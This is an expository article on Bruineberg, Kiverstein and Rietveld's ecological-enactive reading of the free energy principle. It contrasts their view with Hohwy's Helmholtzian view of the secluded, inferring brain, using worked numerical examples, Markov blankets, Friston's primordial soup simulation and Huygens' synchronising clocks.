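# The ecological-enactive reading of the free energy principle by Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld

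## The free energy principle and its two readings

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free energy principle as an account of what any living thing has to do to stay alive. He proposes that organisms maintain their form in changing surroundings by keeping a statistical quantity, their free energy, low. The term here comes from information theory, not thermodynamics. Friston applies the principle to bacteria as well as people, and hopes to base both biology and the science of mind on it.

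Philosophers disagree about what the free energy principle describes. On one reading, it describes a brain working out what lies outside it from sensory input alone. On the other, it describes an organism staying coordinated with its surroundings without having to work anything out. Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher at Monash University, defends the first reading. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, by Jelle Bruineberg, Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld, then all at the University of Amsterdam, defends the second. *Synthese* published the paper online in October 2016 and in print in June 2018.

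### Surprisal and free energy

A living thing of a given kind is usually found in only a few of the states it could conceivably be in. A living person's body temperature, for example, is nearly always about 37 °C and almost never 10 °C. In information theory, the surprisal of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, a state with a probability of one half has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 6.9. A human body temperature of 37 °C therefore has low surprisal, and one of 10 °C has very high surprisal.

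The same goes for places. For a whale, being in the deep sea has low surprisal and being on shore has high surprisal, while the reverse is true for a human. The surprisal of a temperature or place, which is distinct from any feeling of surprise, therefore depends on the creature's body and way of life. Bruineberg and colleagues use the term "embodied surprisal" for surprisal measured against the states in which an organism of a given kind stays viable. An organism that keeps its embodied surprisal low stays, by definition, within those states.

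The difficulty is that an organism cannot look up its own surprisal. To do so it would need the full probability distribution of the states in which it is viable, and it has no access to that. Friston's answer borrows a device from statistics: replace the quantity that nobody can compute with another that one can compute and that never falls below it. The replacement is variational free energy, F:

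F = KL[q(x) || p(x|s)] − ln p(s)

Here, s is a sensory state, the stimulation arriving at the organism's receptors, and x is the state of the environment that produced it. The probability of the sensory state is p(s), and its surprisal is −ln p(s). The posterior, p(x|s), gives the probability of each environmental state given the sensory state. The organism's internal condition encodes the variational density, q(x), a probability distribution over environmental states that approximates the posterior. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q(x) differs from p(x|s). It is the average of ln[q(x)/p(x|s)] over all x, weighted by q(x).

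This divergence is never negative, because ln z is at most z − 1 for any positive number z. If z is p(x|s) divided by q(x), its average weighted by q(x) is at most 1, since the posterior probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ln z is at most zero. The divergence is that average with its sign reversed, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only when q matches the posterior exactly. Free energy is surprisal plus this divergence, so it can equal surprisal but never fall below it.

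Written this way, the formula contains the posterior and the surprisal, which the organism lacks, but it can be rewritten without them. Multiplying p(x|s) by p(s) gives p(x,s), the probability that an environmental state and a sensory state occur together, so the two terms combine into the average, under q, of ln q(x) − ln p(x,s). The joint distribution p(x,s) is the generative model, and on Friston's account the organism embodies both it and q. Computing surprisal, by contrast, would require adding up p(x,s) over every state the environment might be in, which is usually infeasible.

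An example with invented numbers illustrates the bound. Suppose a room is either cold or warm, and an animal's skin sensors register a chill. The generative model assigns a probability of 0.18 to "cold room and chill" and 0.08 to "warm room and chill". The chill then has a total probability of 0.26 and a surprisal of 1.35. If the animal's internal state treats cold and warm as equally likely, its free energy is 1.43. If the internal state shifts to the posterior, about 69% cold, free energy drops to 1.35, the lowest it can go while the sensors still register a chill.

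This algebra does not by itself show that minimising free energy keeps an organism alive. The p in the formula belongs to the organism's own generative model, whereas embodied surprisal depends on what its body requires, and the two can differ. Bruineberg and colleagues imagine an internal mechanism that regulates temperature towards 38 °C in a body that needs 37 °C. Such a mechanism could meet its own expectations perfectly and still do harm. *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’* (Bruineberg, 2017) treats the match between the two distributions as an assumption, namely that evolution and development have left the organism expecting roughly the states it needs. That assumption is plausible for creatures with a long line of surviving ancestors, but it does not follow from the inequality, and the slogan that organisms survive by minimising free energy depends on it.

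### A quantity, a principle and a theory of neurons

Much of the disagreement with Hohwy depends on distinguishing free energy, the free energy principle and predictive coding, which share a vocabulary. Free energy is a quantity. A statistician can minimise it when fitting a model to any data, replacing a sum or integral that is too hard to compute with a search for the best q. The free energy principle is the claim that living systems hold themselves together by keeping this quantity low. Predictive coding is a theory of how neurons work. According to this theory, each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below, and only the prediction error, the part of the signal that the prediction missed, travels upwards. The brain weights these errors by how reliable it expects them to be.

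The free energy principle could hold where predictive coding does not, for example in bacteria, which have no cortex. The success of predictive coding in, for instance, the visual system also does not show that whole organisms obey the principle. According to a footnote in the version of the paper reprinted as a chapter of Bruineberg's dissertation, *Anticipating Affordances* (2018), predictive coding always has a formal relation to free energy but need not have one to the principle.

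In *The self-evidencing brain* (2014), Hohwy does not separate the free energy principle from predictive coding. He calls his theory prediction error minimization and holds that minimizing prediction error is the only principle of the brain's activity. He adds in parentheses that, because free energy is the sum of prediction error over time, the theory "is also known as the free-energy principle". Bruineberg and colleagues call this "confusing, if not simply wrong". The distinction matters because, if the two are one theory, the principle implies everything that predictive coding implies about brains and their access to the world, and anyone drawn to the principle for biological reasons must also accept Hohwy's philosophy of mind.

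### The Helmholtzian reading

That philosophy of mind goes back to the nineteenth century, when Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference. He held that sensations are signs from which the perceiver infers, without noticing, what caused them. The psychologist Richard Gregory developed the idea in 1980 by treating perceptions as hypotheses. Bruineberg reduces the tradition to two commitments: that perception and action aim to discover the hidden causal structure of the environment, and that they do so by a process continuous with, or at least analogous to, scientific hypothesis testing. Helmholtz and Gregory applied the idea of inference only to perception, but their modern successors extend it to action, which they treat as the brain's way of running experiments.

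Hohwy assumes that prediction error minimization is true and asks what follows. He starts from a problem that every perceiver faces. Ideally, a perceiver would correct its picture of the world by comparing it with the world, but this would require access to the world independent of the picture, which no perceiver has. The brain can instead compare the input it predicted with the input it received. When its predictions keep succeeding, its model has come to carry information about the causes of the input. On this view, the brain perceives by revising its model to fit the input and acts by changing the input to fit the model. Friston calls the latter active inference. According to Hohwy, even an arm movement begins as a prediction of how the arm will feel, which the reflexes then make true.

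Hohwy borrows the notion of self-evidencing from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel to describe the brain's position. For example, you see a footprint in the snow, and the best explanation is a burglar. The burglar hypothesis explains the footprint, and the footprint is your evidence for the hypothesis. This circle is fine as long as nobody questions the footprint. But if someone suggests that hoaxers made it, you can't settle the doubt by pointing out how well a burglar would explain it. You would need other evidence, such as a broken lock.

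Hohwy argues that the brain is in the same position as someone in the burglar case who has no other evidence to consult. Its model explains its sensory input, and that input is the only evidence for the model. Any single experience can be checked against others, but sensory input as a whole can't be checked independently, because that would mean crawling out of one's own brain. The circle therefore draws a boundary that separates the model and its evidence from the causes of that evidence, which the brain can only infer. Hohwy calls the mind "inferentially secluded" for this reason, and he accepts that scepticism about the external world comes with this. He also denies that more complex machinery would help. More and better samples of rainfall are still only samples, and likewise a brain with many levels and fast feedback is secluded in exactly the same sense as a crude device with two or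 three levels.

Hohwy's view stops short of solipsism, because he says that seclusion has to be balanced against openness. A model cut off from the world would receive no prediction errors and could not improve. The errors are the world's feedback, and in that sense such a brain is "supervised directly by the truth". Even those who accept the theory disagree about how secluded the mind is. The philosopher Andy Clark agrees that the brain infers the causes of its input, but concludes that this machinery puts no worrying barrier between mind and world, because it is how creatures like us come to perceive the world at all. The claim that the mind is secluded therefore needs more support than the claim that the brain must infer. Hohwy supports it by arguing that no evidence could ever come from outside the circle.

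Hohwy's view has changed little since. His article *A metaphysics for predictive processing* (2025) still describes perception as internal, with "only indirect access" to the external world, and reads Helmholtz's response to Kant as anticipating self-evidencing. It combines this with structural realism, broadly the view that what we can know of the world is its structure. MIT Press published his fullest statement, *The self-evidencing agent*, in February 2026. The book extends self-evidencing from brains to agents and from perception to decision, value and consciousness. In the introductory chapter, Hohwy (2026) describes the agent's situation as "inescapable causal embedding but with profound epistemic solitude", and says he is suspicious of philosophies that stress only the disconnected side of experience or only the connected one.

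Hohwy now treats the free energy principle as an a priori method that observation does not confirm or refute, comparable to the principle of least action in physics. Evidence bears instead on "process theories", such as predictive coding, which describe how particular brains or bodies conform to the principle. This is close to the distinction that Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld had accused him of missing. He still disagrees with them, because he now derives his claim of solitude from the principle itself. Opponents therefore have to dispute what the principle implies, and can no longer answer him by pointing out that predictive coding is a separate theory.

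### The ecological-enactive reading

Bruineberg and colleagues come to the principle from two traditions that reject Helmholtz's view of perception as inference. Ecological psychology, which goes back to James Gibson, holds that an animal's surroundings are rich in information that a skilled perceiver can pick up without inference. Enactivism holds that mind grows out of the processes by which living things maintain themselves. Friston starts from an organism keeping its form in a changing world, which seems to them to be where the enactivists start too. Bruineberg and colleagues take free energy to measure "dis-attunement", the degree to which an organism's internal dynamics are out of tune with those of its environment.

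On this account, an organism is in tune with a set of affordances, or possibilities for action. Bruineberg and colleagues define an affordance as a relation between an aspect of the material environment and the abilities available in a form of life, which is roughly the way a species or community lives. Bruineberg's example is the Staalmeestersbrug, a drawbridge in the centre of Amsterdam. Its affordances include crossing on foot or by bicycle, photographing the canal, and attaching a padlock as a token of love. Attaching the padlock depends both on the bridge's steel cables and on people who know the custom. Affordances are plentiful but limited, since nobody can drink from the bridge or pick it up.

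At any given moment, most of what an environment affords does not move an animal to act. A hungry person is drawn to eat an apple, and a cold person to wrap up in a blanket. To explain this selectivity, Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld appeal to action readiness, the internal states that prepare an animal, given its abilities and current sensory state, to deal with its situation. The first bars of music in a ballroom make a practised dancer ready for a tango or a waltz, and small movements by the partner that would otherwise have gone unnoticed then matter to the dancer. They hold that perception largely consists in this getting ready.

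They say that every animal tends towards an optimal grip on its situation, meaning that it tends to become well placed to act on the affordances that matter. The idea comes from phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, but Bruineberg ties it to an experiment on boxers. Hristovski, Davids and colleagues varied the distance between boxers and a punchbag. From far away the boxers jabbed, and from close up they threw hooks and uppercuts. At about 0.6 of an arm's length they threw the most varied mixture of punches and could switch freely between them. Bruineberg takes this to be a measurable form of good grip, and expects an expert boxer to be drawn towards that distance. But the experimenters set the distance, so their result shows where flexibility peaks, not whether boxers seek out that distance. The result also falls far short of showing that grip is a basic concern of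 every living animal, and Bruineberg claims the formal treatment only for some domains of skilled action.

Bruineberg and colleagues use these notions to reinterpret the formula without changing it. Both sides accept that a generative model is, mathematically, a joint distribution over sensory states and their causes. Hohwy thinks this distribution corresponds to a model in the organism, which the brain uses to predict its input and infer the causes. Bruineberg and colleagues think it corresponds to a system of interacting states of action readiness, which steers the animal's dealings with its niche and need not represent that niche at all. They rely on Friston's remark that an agent does not have a model of its world but is one. On their minimal interpretation, this means that the animal's structure and skills complement its niche, and that animal and niche together settle towards an equilibrium.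 The mathematics is compatible with both interpretations, so any choice between them has to rest on what the principle is for and what kind of system satisfies it.

Bruineberg and colleagues give three arguments for the ecological-enactive reading. First, they argue that an animal and its environment keep free energy low together, so the principle is about more than brains. Second, they argue that active inference differs from hypothesis testing, because an organism has a stake in the outcome. If the brain were a scientist, it would be a crooked one. Third, they argue that the inference involved is too weak to support the Helmholtzian reading. By the same standard, two pendulum clocks that synchronize through a shared beam would count as inferring each other's states, with the beam serving as the statistical boundary known as a Markov blanket.

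It is less clear how much the claims are supposed to prove, because the paper states its conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. In the introduction, Bruineberg and colleagues set out to show that the free energy principle and the Helmholtzian account are "conceptually independent". In the abstract, they call a Helmholtzian view of perception "incompatible" with predictive coding under the principle. Taken strictly, these conclusions exclude each other, because the truth of one theory rules out any theory incompatible with it but leaves open whether an independent theory is true.

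Part of the conflict disappears because the introduction is about the principle alone, while the abstract is about predictive coding as constrained by the principle. This doesn't resolve the whole conflict, because Bruineberg and colleagues also say in the abstract that the principle's own notion of active inference contradicts the idea that the brain unconsciously tests hypotheses. A Helmholtzian could accept that the principle's notion of inference is too weak to support unconscious inference and still believe in unconscious inference on other grounds, such as experiments on perception. Of the three claims, only the one about hypothesis testing, if correct, would require a Helmholtzian who accepts the principle to give something up.

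## Why staying alive takes action as well as accurate perception

An organism that only perceived would soon die, however accurate its perceptions, and the claim about hypothesis testing builds on this simpler point. Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of a person whose body temperature has reached 39.8 °C. In principle, the person's internal dynamics could adjust until 39.8 °C was the expected temperature. This would remove the mismatch between expected and actual temperature, but the person would not live long. The person needs to bring the temperature down, for instance by going to the doctor.

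Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. An organism stays alive only if its embodied surprisal stays low.
2. It cannot evaluate its embodied surprisal, but it can lower its free energy, which is surprisal plus a divergence.
3. Perception, in Friston's sense of revising internal states, changes only the divergence.
4. Surprisal depends on the organism's sensory states, and only action changes those.
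5. So no organism can stay alive by perception alone. Perception contributes to survival by serving action.
6. Acting takes a body suited to its surroundings, so the whole organism minimises free energy, and not just its brain.

### A hot shower in numbers

Bruineberg later made a similar point with a shower that is too hot. In a version with invented numbers, a bather's generative model gives the water a 20% chance of being too hot. Water that is too hot causes a burning sensation 90% of the time, and comfortable water does so 5% of the time. The total probability of a burning sensation is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, so its surprisal is 1.51.

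| Stage | Sensation | Chance of "too hot" in the bather's internal state | Surprisal | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Burning | 50% | 1.51 | 1.77 |
| After accurate perception | Burning | 82% | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Just after turning the tap | No burning | 82% | 0.25 | 2.78 |
| After perceiving the change | No burning | 3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Accurate perception removes the divergence but leaves the surprisal at 1.51, however long the bather studies the water. Turning the tap until the burning stops lowers the surprisal to 0.25.

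Free energy, however, rises at first, because the bather's internal state is out of date when the burning stops. It falls to 0.25 only once perception updates that state. Action alone lowers the surprisal here, but the bather needs both action and perception to reach the lowest free energy.

### What learning changes

Only action can lower surprisal while the generative model stays the same, but learning changes the model. Bruineberg lists learning as a third way to lower free energy, alongside perception and action. Suppose that after many scaldings the bather comes to expect the water to be too hot 90% of the time. A burning sensation now has a probability of about 0.82 and a surprisal of 0.20. The bather is still being scalded, yet surprisal is lower than the 0.25 reached by turning the tap.

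Bruineberg and colleagues can reply that they meant embodied surprisal, which depends on what the body needs and not on what the bather has learned to expect. Burns injure the bather even if he expects them, so this reply makes the claim about action much more secure. But it creates a problem elsewhere in the argument, because free energy bounds only the surprisal measured against the organism's own model. If a viable human body should be burning only 1% of the time, the embodied surprisal of a burn is 4.61. The resigned bather's free energy can be as low as 0.20, so free energy is not an upper bound on embodied surprisal.

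Bruineberg and colleagues say that free energy is always at least as great as embodied surprisal, but this holds only under a condition they state, that the model matches the body. Their 38 °C example doesn't meet this condition. They also describe the variational density as a stand-in for the body's distribution, although in the formula it approximates the posterior. These distributions are very different in a scalding shower. The posterior gives an 82% probability that the water is too hot, while the body's distribution gives this a very low probability, because the body needs to avoid such water.

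Despite this difficulty, the conclusion that perception is not enough still holds, because it does not depend on the inequality. Knowing that you are burning does not cool you down. The difficulty does affect the explanation of how organisms stay alive. An organism that learned equally from all its experience could settle into a harmful state and find it unsurprising. Some of its expectations therefore have to fit its body and persist despite contrary experience.

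Hohwy agrees that survival takes action. In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017), he argues that a purely passive perceiver would have to change its model in whatever way explained its input. Such organisms, if they survived at all, would be shorter-lived and more prone to hallucination. He and Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld disagree about whether the need for a body shows that the whole organism minimises free energy. A lizard warms itself by finding a sunny rock, so an account of its survival that mentioned only its brain would leave out the legs and the rock, which both help regulate its temperature. But a thermostat also needs a radiator to heat a room, and engineers still say that the thermostat does the regulating. Hohwy can likewise accept that the body and the rock are indispensable and maintain that the brain does the inferring, since he places the processing behind action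 inside the Markov blanket.

### The crooked scientist

If some expectations have to withstand contrary experience, an organism is in one respect unlike a good scientist. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld's second argument develops this contrast:

1. A good scientist gives rival hypotheses a fair chance and drops a hypothesis when the evidence goes against it.
2. In active inference, an organism holds on to the hypothesis that it is alive and well, and changes the world until the evidence agrees.
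3. So active inference is not like honest hypothesis testing.
4. The Helmholtzian reading treats perception and action as a kind of hypothesis testing.
5. So the Helmholtzian reading gets active inference wrong.

Bruineberg and colleagues say that if the brain is a scientist at all, it is a "crooked and fraudulent" one, a phrase they credit to Friston. If every fair test showed that the water in a shower was too hot, a scientist would accept the result and move on, but a person taking the shower would cool the water.

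Scientists intervene in the world too. Hohwy points out that they respond to a failed prediction either by adjusting their model or by changing the samples they take, for example by controlling better for confounding factors. He describes active inference as a search for evidence that would support one's hypotheses, as when someone who suspects a burglar goes to the window to look for footprints. But turning the tap is more like going outside and making the footprints. The search at the window could produce evidence against the burglar hypothesis, whereas the bather keeps turning the tap until "the water is fine" is true.

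The numbers support the charge, at least for the simplest form of active inference, in which an organism changes its sensations to fit its current internal state. If that state accurately gives an 82% chance that the water is too hot, free energy is 1.51 while the burning lasts and 2.78 once it stops, so a bather who acted only to lower free energy at that moment would leave the tap alone. If the state wrongly gives only a 3% chance, free energy is 3.06 while the burning lasts and 0.25 once it stops, so the same bather would act to stop the burning.

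Hohwy accepts something very similar. In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, he imagines a television viewer who expects to be watching the news while a soap opera is on. To change the channel, the viewer might favour "the actually false hypothesis" that a finger is already pressing the button. This creates a prediction error, which goes away when the finger moves.

Hohwy's article lists Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld's paper among its references but does not answer the crooked scientist argument by name, so his reply has to be reconstructed. He would probably say that the crooked scientist is a self-evidencing agent. He holds that an agent keeps its predictions stable and acts to make them true, and that all it cares about is "maintaining itself in its expected states". He also counts action as inference in the same sense as perception, because reducing prediction error over the long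 run approximates Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities given evidence. On this view, there is nothing fraudulent about an agent arranging the evidence for its own existence, because every self-evidencing system does this.

As Bruineberg recounts, Hohwy considers in *The Predictive Mind* (2013) why anyone should minimise prediction error. He rejects the answer that doing so leads to true representations, because he thinks it is circular. He appeals to survival instead: a creature that fails to minimise prediction error falls into disorder. Bruineberg agrees that survival comes first, but thinks Hohwy has not fully worked out what follows from this. If survival comes first, a system does better by moving towards a state that suits it, and not simply by representing the world more accurately.

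The reply keeps the word "inference" but gives up part of the comparison with science, because an organism for which "I am alive" turns out to be false is dead and cannot revise its theory. Even so, the argument does more damage to the idea that organisms ultimately aim at truth than to the idea that they infer. Bruineberg adds to the shower example that the bather has shampoo in both eyes and has to feel along the wall before reaching for the tap. This is a way of finding something out, which Bruineberg allows as long as it serves the movement towards a better state. A Helmholtzian could accept that and still call the finding out unconscious inference, because an inquiry can serve a practical goal and still aim at accuracy, as a doctor's diagnosis does.

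### Beliefs and preferences

Newer models of active inference can accommodate this kind of doctor. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum distinguish two theories that often share a name. One, which they call optimistic predictive processing, explains action by expectations of good outcomes that resist revision. They cite the crooked scientist paper as an example. The theory answers the old puzzle of why creatures that minimise prediction error do not sit in a dark room, where nothing unpredictable happens. On this theory, a creature expects a full stomach, so hunger creates errors that it can remove only by leaving the room to eat.

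The other theory, preference predictive processing, goes back to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues. An agent of this kind compares courses of action by their expected free energy, which has two parts. Ambiguity reflects how much uncertainty a course of action would resolve, and risk reflects how far its likely results are from the outcomes the agent prefers. The model stores these preferences separately from the agent's beliefs about the world. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but only encounters blue. It learns that its surroundings are blue but still prefers red.

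A bather built like this could correctly believe that the water is too hot, prefer not to burn, and work out that turning the tap would help. None of this requires a false belief, which undercuts the claim that an organism has to rig its hypotheses in order to act. This account comes from *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, co-written by Bruineberg, who was first author on the original argument. That paper is about motivation, though, and does not set out to defend Helmholtz's view.

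Some advocates of active inference would say that preferences are still only beliefs, since the model represents them as a probability distribution over what the agent expects to observe. Junker and colleagues reply that a state should be classified by what it does, and that preferences behave like desires. They guide the choice of action and do not change simply because the agent learns what its environment is like. If Junker and colleagues are right, the agent's inferences can be unbiased, but the theory can no longer explain the whole mind by prediction alone.

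The older, optimistic theory also has a problem, raised by the philosopher Colin Klein. Suppose a thirsty person drinks water because they stubbornly predict that they will. The prediction has to resist revision, because otherwise a long spell of thirst could lead the person to stop expecting a drink. But the prediction should change if the water turns out to be contaminated, and any list of exceptions written into it would be endless. A theory that separates desires from beliefs avoids this problem, because the person can stop wanting the water without changing their other beliefs. The objection is weaker against the expectation of a body temperature near 37 °C, which a person never has reason to give up, than against the many goals that people acquire and abandon.

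### Where goals come from

Acquired goals matter to the ecological-enactive account because it tries to explain more than survival. The neuroscientist Anil Seth offers a simpler view, on which organisms act to keep vital quantities within bounds. When blood sugar drops, for example, the resulting errors can lead the body to burn fat or the person to eat a banana. Bruineberg thinks this improves on the purely Helmholtzian picture because it explains why the bather gets out of the shower. But it does not explain why a philosopher skips dinner to finish a paper, or how the philosopher decides to end the next sentence.

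Bruineberg also wants to explain goals rather than add them as a separate ingredient. On the account he shares with Kiverstein and Rietveld, goals come from the tendency towards an optimal grip, shaped by a person's skills and the practices they take part in. For instance, a footballer sees a gap between two defenders as a place to run into when a teammate is advancing on the left. When the footballer's own side is defending a corner, the same gap only makes the player ready for a counterattack. On this view, the player sees the gap as something to run into without first representing the pitch and then consulting a separate goal.

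The expectations behind such skills cannot come just from observing the world as it is, because someone who learned only that way might, like the resigned bather, come to expect the wrong things. Friston suggests that one way to instill the right expectations is to "marinate an agent in the statistics of an optimal world" created by parents and teachers. In a 2009 simulation by Friston and colleagues, an agent first watched a correct sequence of movements without being able to intervene. Once it could act, it acted to make its observations match that sequence. Bruineberg compares this to how adults set up situations that teach infants what to attend to, though he admits that research on active inference has done little to explain how anyone learns optimistic expectations.

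Bruineberg also raises the objection that appealing to skills and practices only moves the problem, because practices already have purposes. He answers that the appeal splits the problem into two questions: why a practice has its purpose, and how a person comes to take part in it competently. This seems useful for football or shaking hands, where nobody invents the purpose anew. It helps less when people go against a practice. Bruineberg notes that refusing to shake hands can be a political statement, but being attuned to the custom does not explain why someone chooses to break it.

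### Precision and the problem of relevance

Bruineberg and colleagues explain how one possibility comes to matter more than others at a given moment by appealing to precision weighting, the brain's adjustment for how reliable it expects each prediction error to be. In one of their examples, a desk affords reading, typing and drinking coffee, but when the phone rings, answering it stands out. In another, a person falling on the stairs needs to regain balance, and this matters more than anything else the staircase affords. On this account, high precision makes an affordance stand out, and the person is ready to act on it without first comparing all the alternatives.

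This works only if something gives high precision to the right things. Junker and colleagues warn against explaining action by positing an agent who adjusts precision as needed, because that would put a second agent inside the first and leave the second agent's choices unexplained. They raise this objection against optimistic predictive processing in general, but it applies here too. Saying that the phone stands out because its ring has high precision does not yet explain why the hum of the fridge has low precision, or why the same ring matters less during a fire.

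Philosophers use the terms "problem of relevance" and "frame problem" for the general difficulty of explaining how a creature picks out what matters, even in a situation it has never met before, without checking everything else. *What active inference still can't do* (October 2025) argues that a recent account that claims to solve the problem with active inference fails, and that previous active inference attempts and every other framework in cognitive science have failed too.

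That conclusion does not refute the grip account, because Bruineberg never claimed to have solved the problem of relevance. In 2017, he wrote that active inference does not solve it and that people who study active inference should treat it as central. But the criticism does apply to any stronger claim that precision weighting explains why the right affordances stand out. To explain that, Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld would have to show how an organism's history and skills set the right precisions in unfamiliar situations.

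*Framing the Predictive Mind*, which revisits the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's arguments about the frame problem, suggests that the problem may be especially hard for predictive processing because the theory is meant to explain all cognition without any outside mechanism. The grip account is less restricted, since it can appeal to a person's training and to how other people have arranged the surroundings. These narrow down what is likely to matter at a desk or on a football pitch, but they help less when a situation is new to everyone involved.

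## Whether synchronisation counts as inference

Even if the brain is nothing like a scientist, Hohwy can still argue that the mind is secluded, because his argument depends only on what the brain has access to. Bruineberg and colleagues find a clear version of this argument in a 2013 article by Clark, who compares the brain to a black box. Signals flow in and out of the box, but it has direct access only to changes in its own states. In a brain, these states include spike trains, the sequences of electrical pulses that neurons fire. The box can issue motor commands, but the results reach it only as more signals, so it has to infer what the source of the signals is like from the signals alone.

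The argument starts from the philosopher Chris Eliasmith's observation that an animal can use only the information that reaches it through its sensory receptors. "Information" here just means energy passing from a transmitter to a receiver, as when light reaches the eye. Bruineberg and colleagues accept this but deny that the brain must therefore infer what lies beyond the receptors. The brain would need to infer this if the signals were too poor to guide the animal by themselves, as Helmholtz thought, but ecological psychologists think the signals are rich enough.

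### Dominoes and Markov blankets

Both sides use a concept from statistics, the Markov blanket, to describe the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues introduce the idea with a row of dominoes. In a version with invented numbers, each falling tile has a 90% chance of knocking over the next. If you know only that the first tile has fallen, the third has an 81% chance of falling. If you know that the second has fallen, the chance is 90%, whether the first tile or somebody's finger knocked it over. Knowing about the first tile doesn't help you predict the third once you know the state of the second.

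A Markov blanket does the same for a larger set of states. If i stands for the states inside, x for those outside and b for the blanket, then

p(i, x | b) = p(i | b) p(x | b)

For a single node in a causal network, the blanket consists of the node's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Friston divides an organism's blanket into sensory states, which internal states do not influence, and active states, which external states do not influence. In a cell, for example, he treats the surface membrane as sensory and the protein filaments beneath it as active.

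The first and third tiles are still connected, because they are independent only given the second. If nobody interferes and the third tile falls, the first must have fallen too, so the third carries information about the first. But the third tile would fall in the same way if a finger had pushed the second. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld build on the connection between the tiles, while Hohwy builds on the fact that one can't tell from the third tile's fall what made the second one fall.

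### The primordial soup

*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) argued that Markov blankets form naturally wherever things interact only at short range, and that whatever is inside a blanket will appear to infer what is outside it. Friston illustrated this by simulating a "primordial soup" of 128 particles. Each particle had a position, a velocity and three chaotically varying quantities that represented its electrochemical state. Particles influenced each other's electrochemistry only when close together. They attracted each other if their electrochemical states were synchronised and repelled each other otherwise.

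After 2,048 simulated seconds, Friston picked out the eight most interconnected particles as the inside of a system. The particles that shielded these eight formed the blanket, and the other 82 were outside. He then tested whether the electrochemical activity of the inner particles could predict the movements of the outer ones, with which they had no direct contact. As a control, he reversed the outer particles' movements in time, which destroyed any real relationship. Five of the 82 outer particles were more predictable than any in the control, and he put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052. The most predictable outer particle was also the farthest from the inside.

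Friston attributes the result to generalised synchrony, in which the states of coupled chaotic systems become systematically related. He calls it inference on mathematical grounds. On average, the inner and active states move towards the states that the system occupies most often. Those states depend on what is likely to be happening outside, given the blanket, so the inner states change as if they were tracking the outer ones. If one interprets the inner states as encoding a probability distribution over the outer ones, their movement lowers free energy. In his words, they "will appear to engage in some form of Bayesian inference".

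Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found technical faults in this derivation and gave a counterexample to its central lemma. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, replied that some of the criticisms were correct but that none undermined the principle.

Friston, rather than the particles, made the predictions in the simulation. He fitted a statistical model that used the inner particles' activity both before and up to 16 seconds after each moment, although in the clearest case the inner activity seemed to change before the outer particle moved. His result shows that the inner particles carry information about distant ones. This is not enough to show that they infer anything, because tree rings also carry information about past summers, and we don't take trees to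 be inferring the weather.

Bruineberg and colleagues make a similar criticism. As they understand it, Friston's "inference" is just the process by which the two sides of a blanket come to have high mutual information, so that the state of each helps predict the state of the other. They reserve "inference" for probabilistic relations between representations, and doubt that anything in the soup is a representation.

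### Two clocks on a beam

They make the point with a simpler system, which Friston also mentions. In the seventeenth century, the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens noticed that the pendulums of two clocks hanging from the same beam came to swing in time with each other. Each pendulum moves the beam slightly as it swings, and the beam's movement alters the timing of the other pendulum until the two share a rhythm.

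Whether the clocks synchronise depends on the whole arrangement. They will not synchronise if someone holds the beam still, or if their natural periods differ too much. The beam must be neither too rigid nor too flexible, and it has to move in the right direction.

By Friston's standard, each clock infers the state of the other. The beam acts as the Markov blanket, and each clock is a generative model of its environment, the other clock. When the clocks synchronise, the divergence in the free energy formula falls to zero and their average surprisal reaches its minimum. One could therefore describe the first clock as maximising the evidence for its model of the second.

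Bruineberg and colleagues accept that the clocks' synchronisation can be described as inference but call this description "unnecessary". The coupling already explains why the clocks synchronise, and neither clock has a privileged role in the explanation. If either clock infers the other's state, both do, in the same sense. Bruineberg and colleagues concede that clocks are not alive and limit the claim to "this minimal level". But the example counts against any argument that moves directly from a Markov blanket to a secluded mind, since the same argument would imply that a clock is secluded too.

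Holding the beam still shows that the clocks affect each other only through the beam. It doesn't show that they are independent given the beam's position at a particular moment, which is doubtful. Once they swing in step, seeing one pendulum helps you work out where the other is, even if you already know where the beam is. This does little harm to the argument, which requires only a boundary that all influence has to cross.

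A more serious difficulty is that an unnecessary description can still be true. A pocket calculator adds, even though an engineer could explain everything it does in terms of voltages, without mentioning addition. According to *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?*, the statistical and dynamical descriptions of how a system's states change are mathematically equivalent, so the mathematics alone gives no reason to prefer the description in terms of coupling.

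Describing brains as making inferences would be worthwhile if it explained something that describing them as coupled to their environments did not. Perceptual error might be an example. Two clocks can be out of step, but neither can mistake the other for something else, as a walker can mistake a rope for a snake. A Helmholtzian can say that the walker's brain settled on a false hypothesis. On the ecological-enactive reading, the walker was ready for the wrong thing, but this leaves unexplained what made it wrong, since jumping back from a rope may do no harm.

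### The evil demon

Hohwy uses the same clocks to support the opposite view. In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, he imagines an agent whose sensory input comes entirely from a demon like the one in Descartes's *Meditations*. The agent seems to see trains, fruit and friends, but only the demon is on the other side of the blanket. Since an ordinary world could produce the same input, nothing in the agent's evidence can rule the demon out. Hohwy has already accepted scepticism, and he asks whether action could provide a way out of it.

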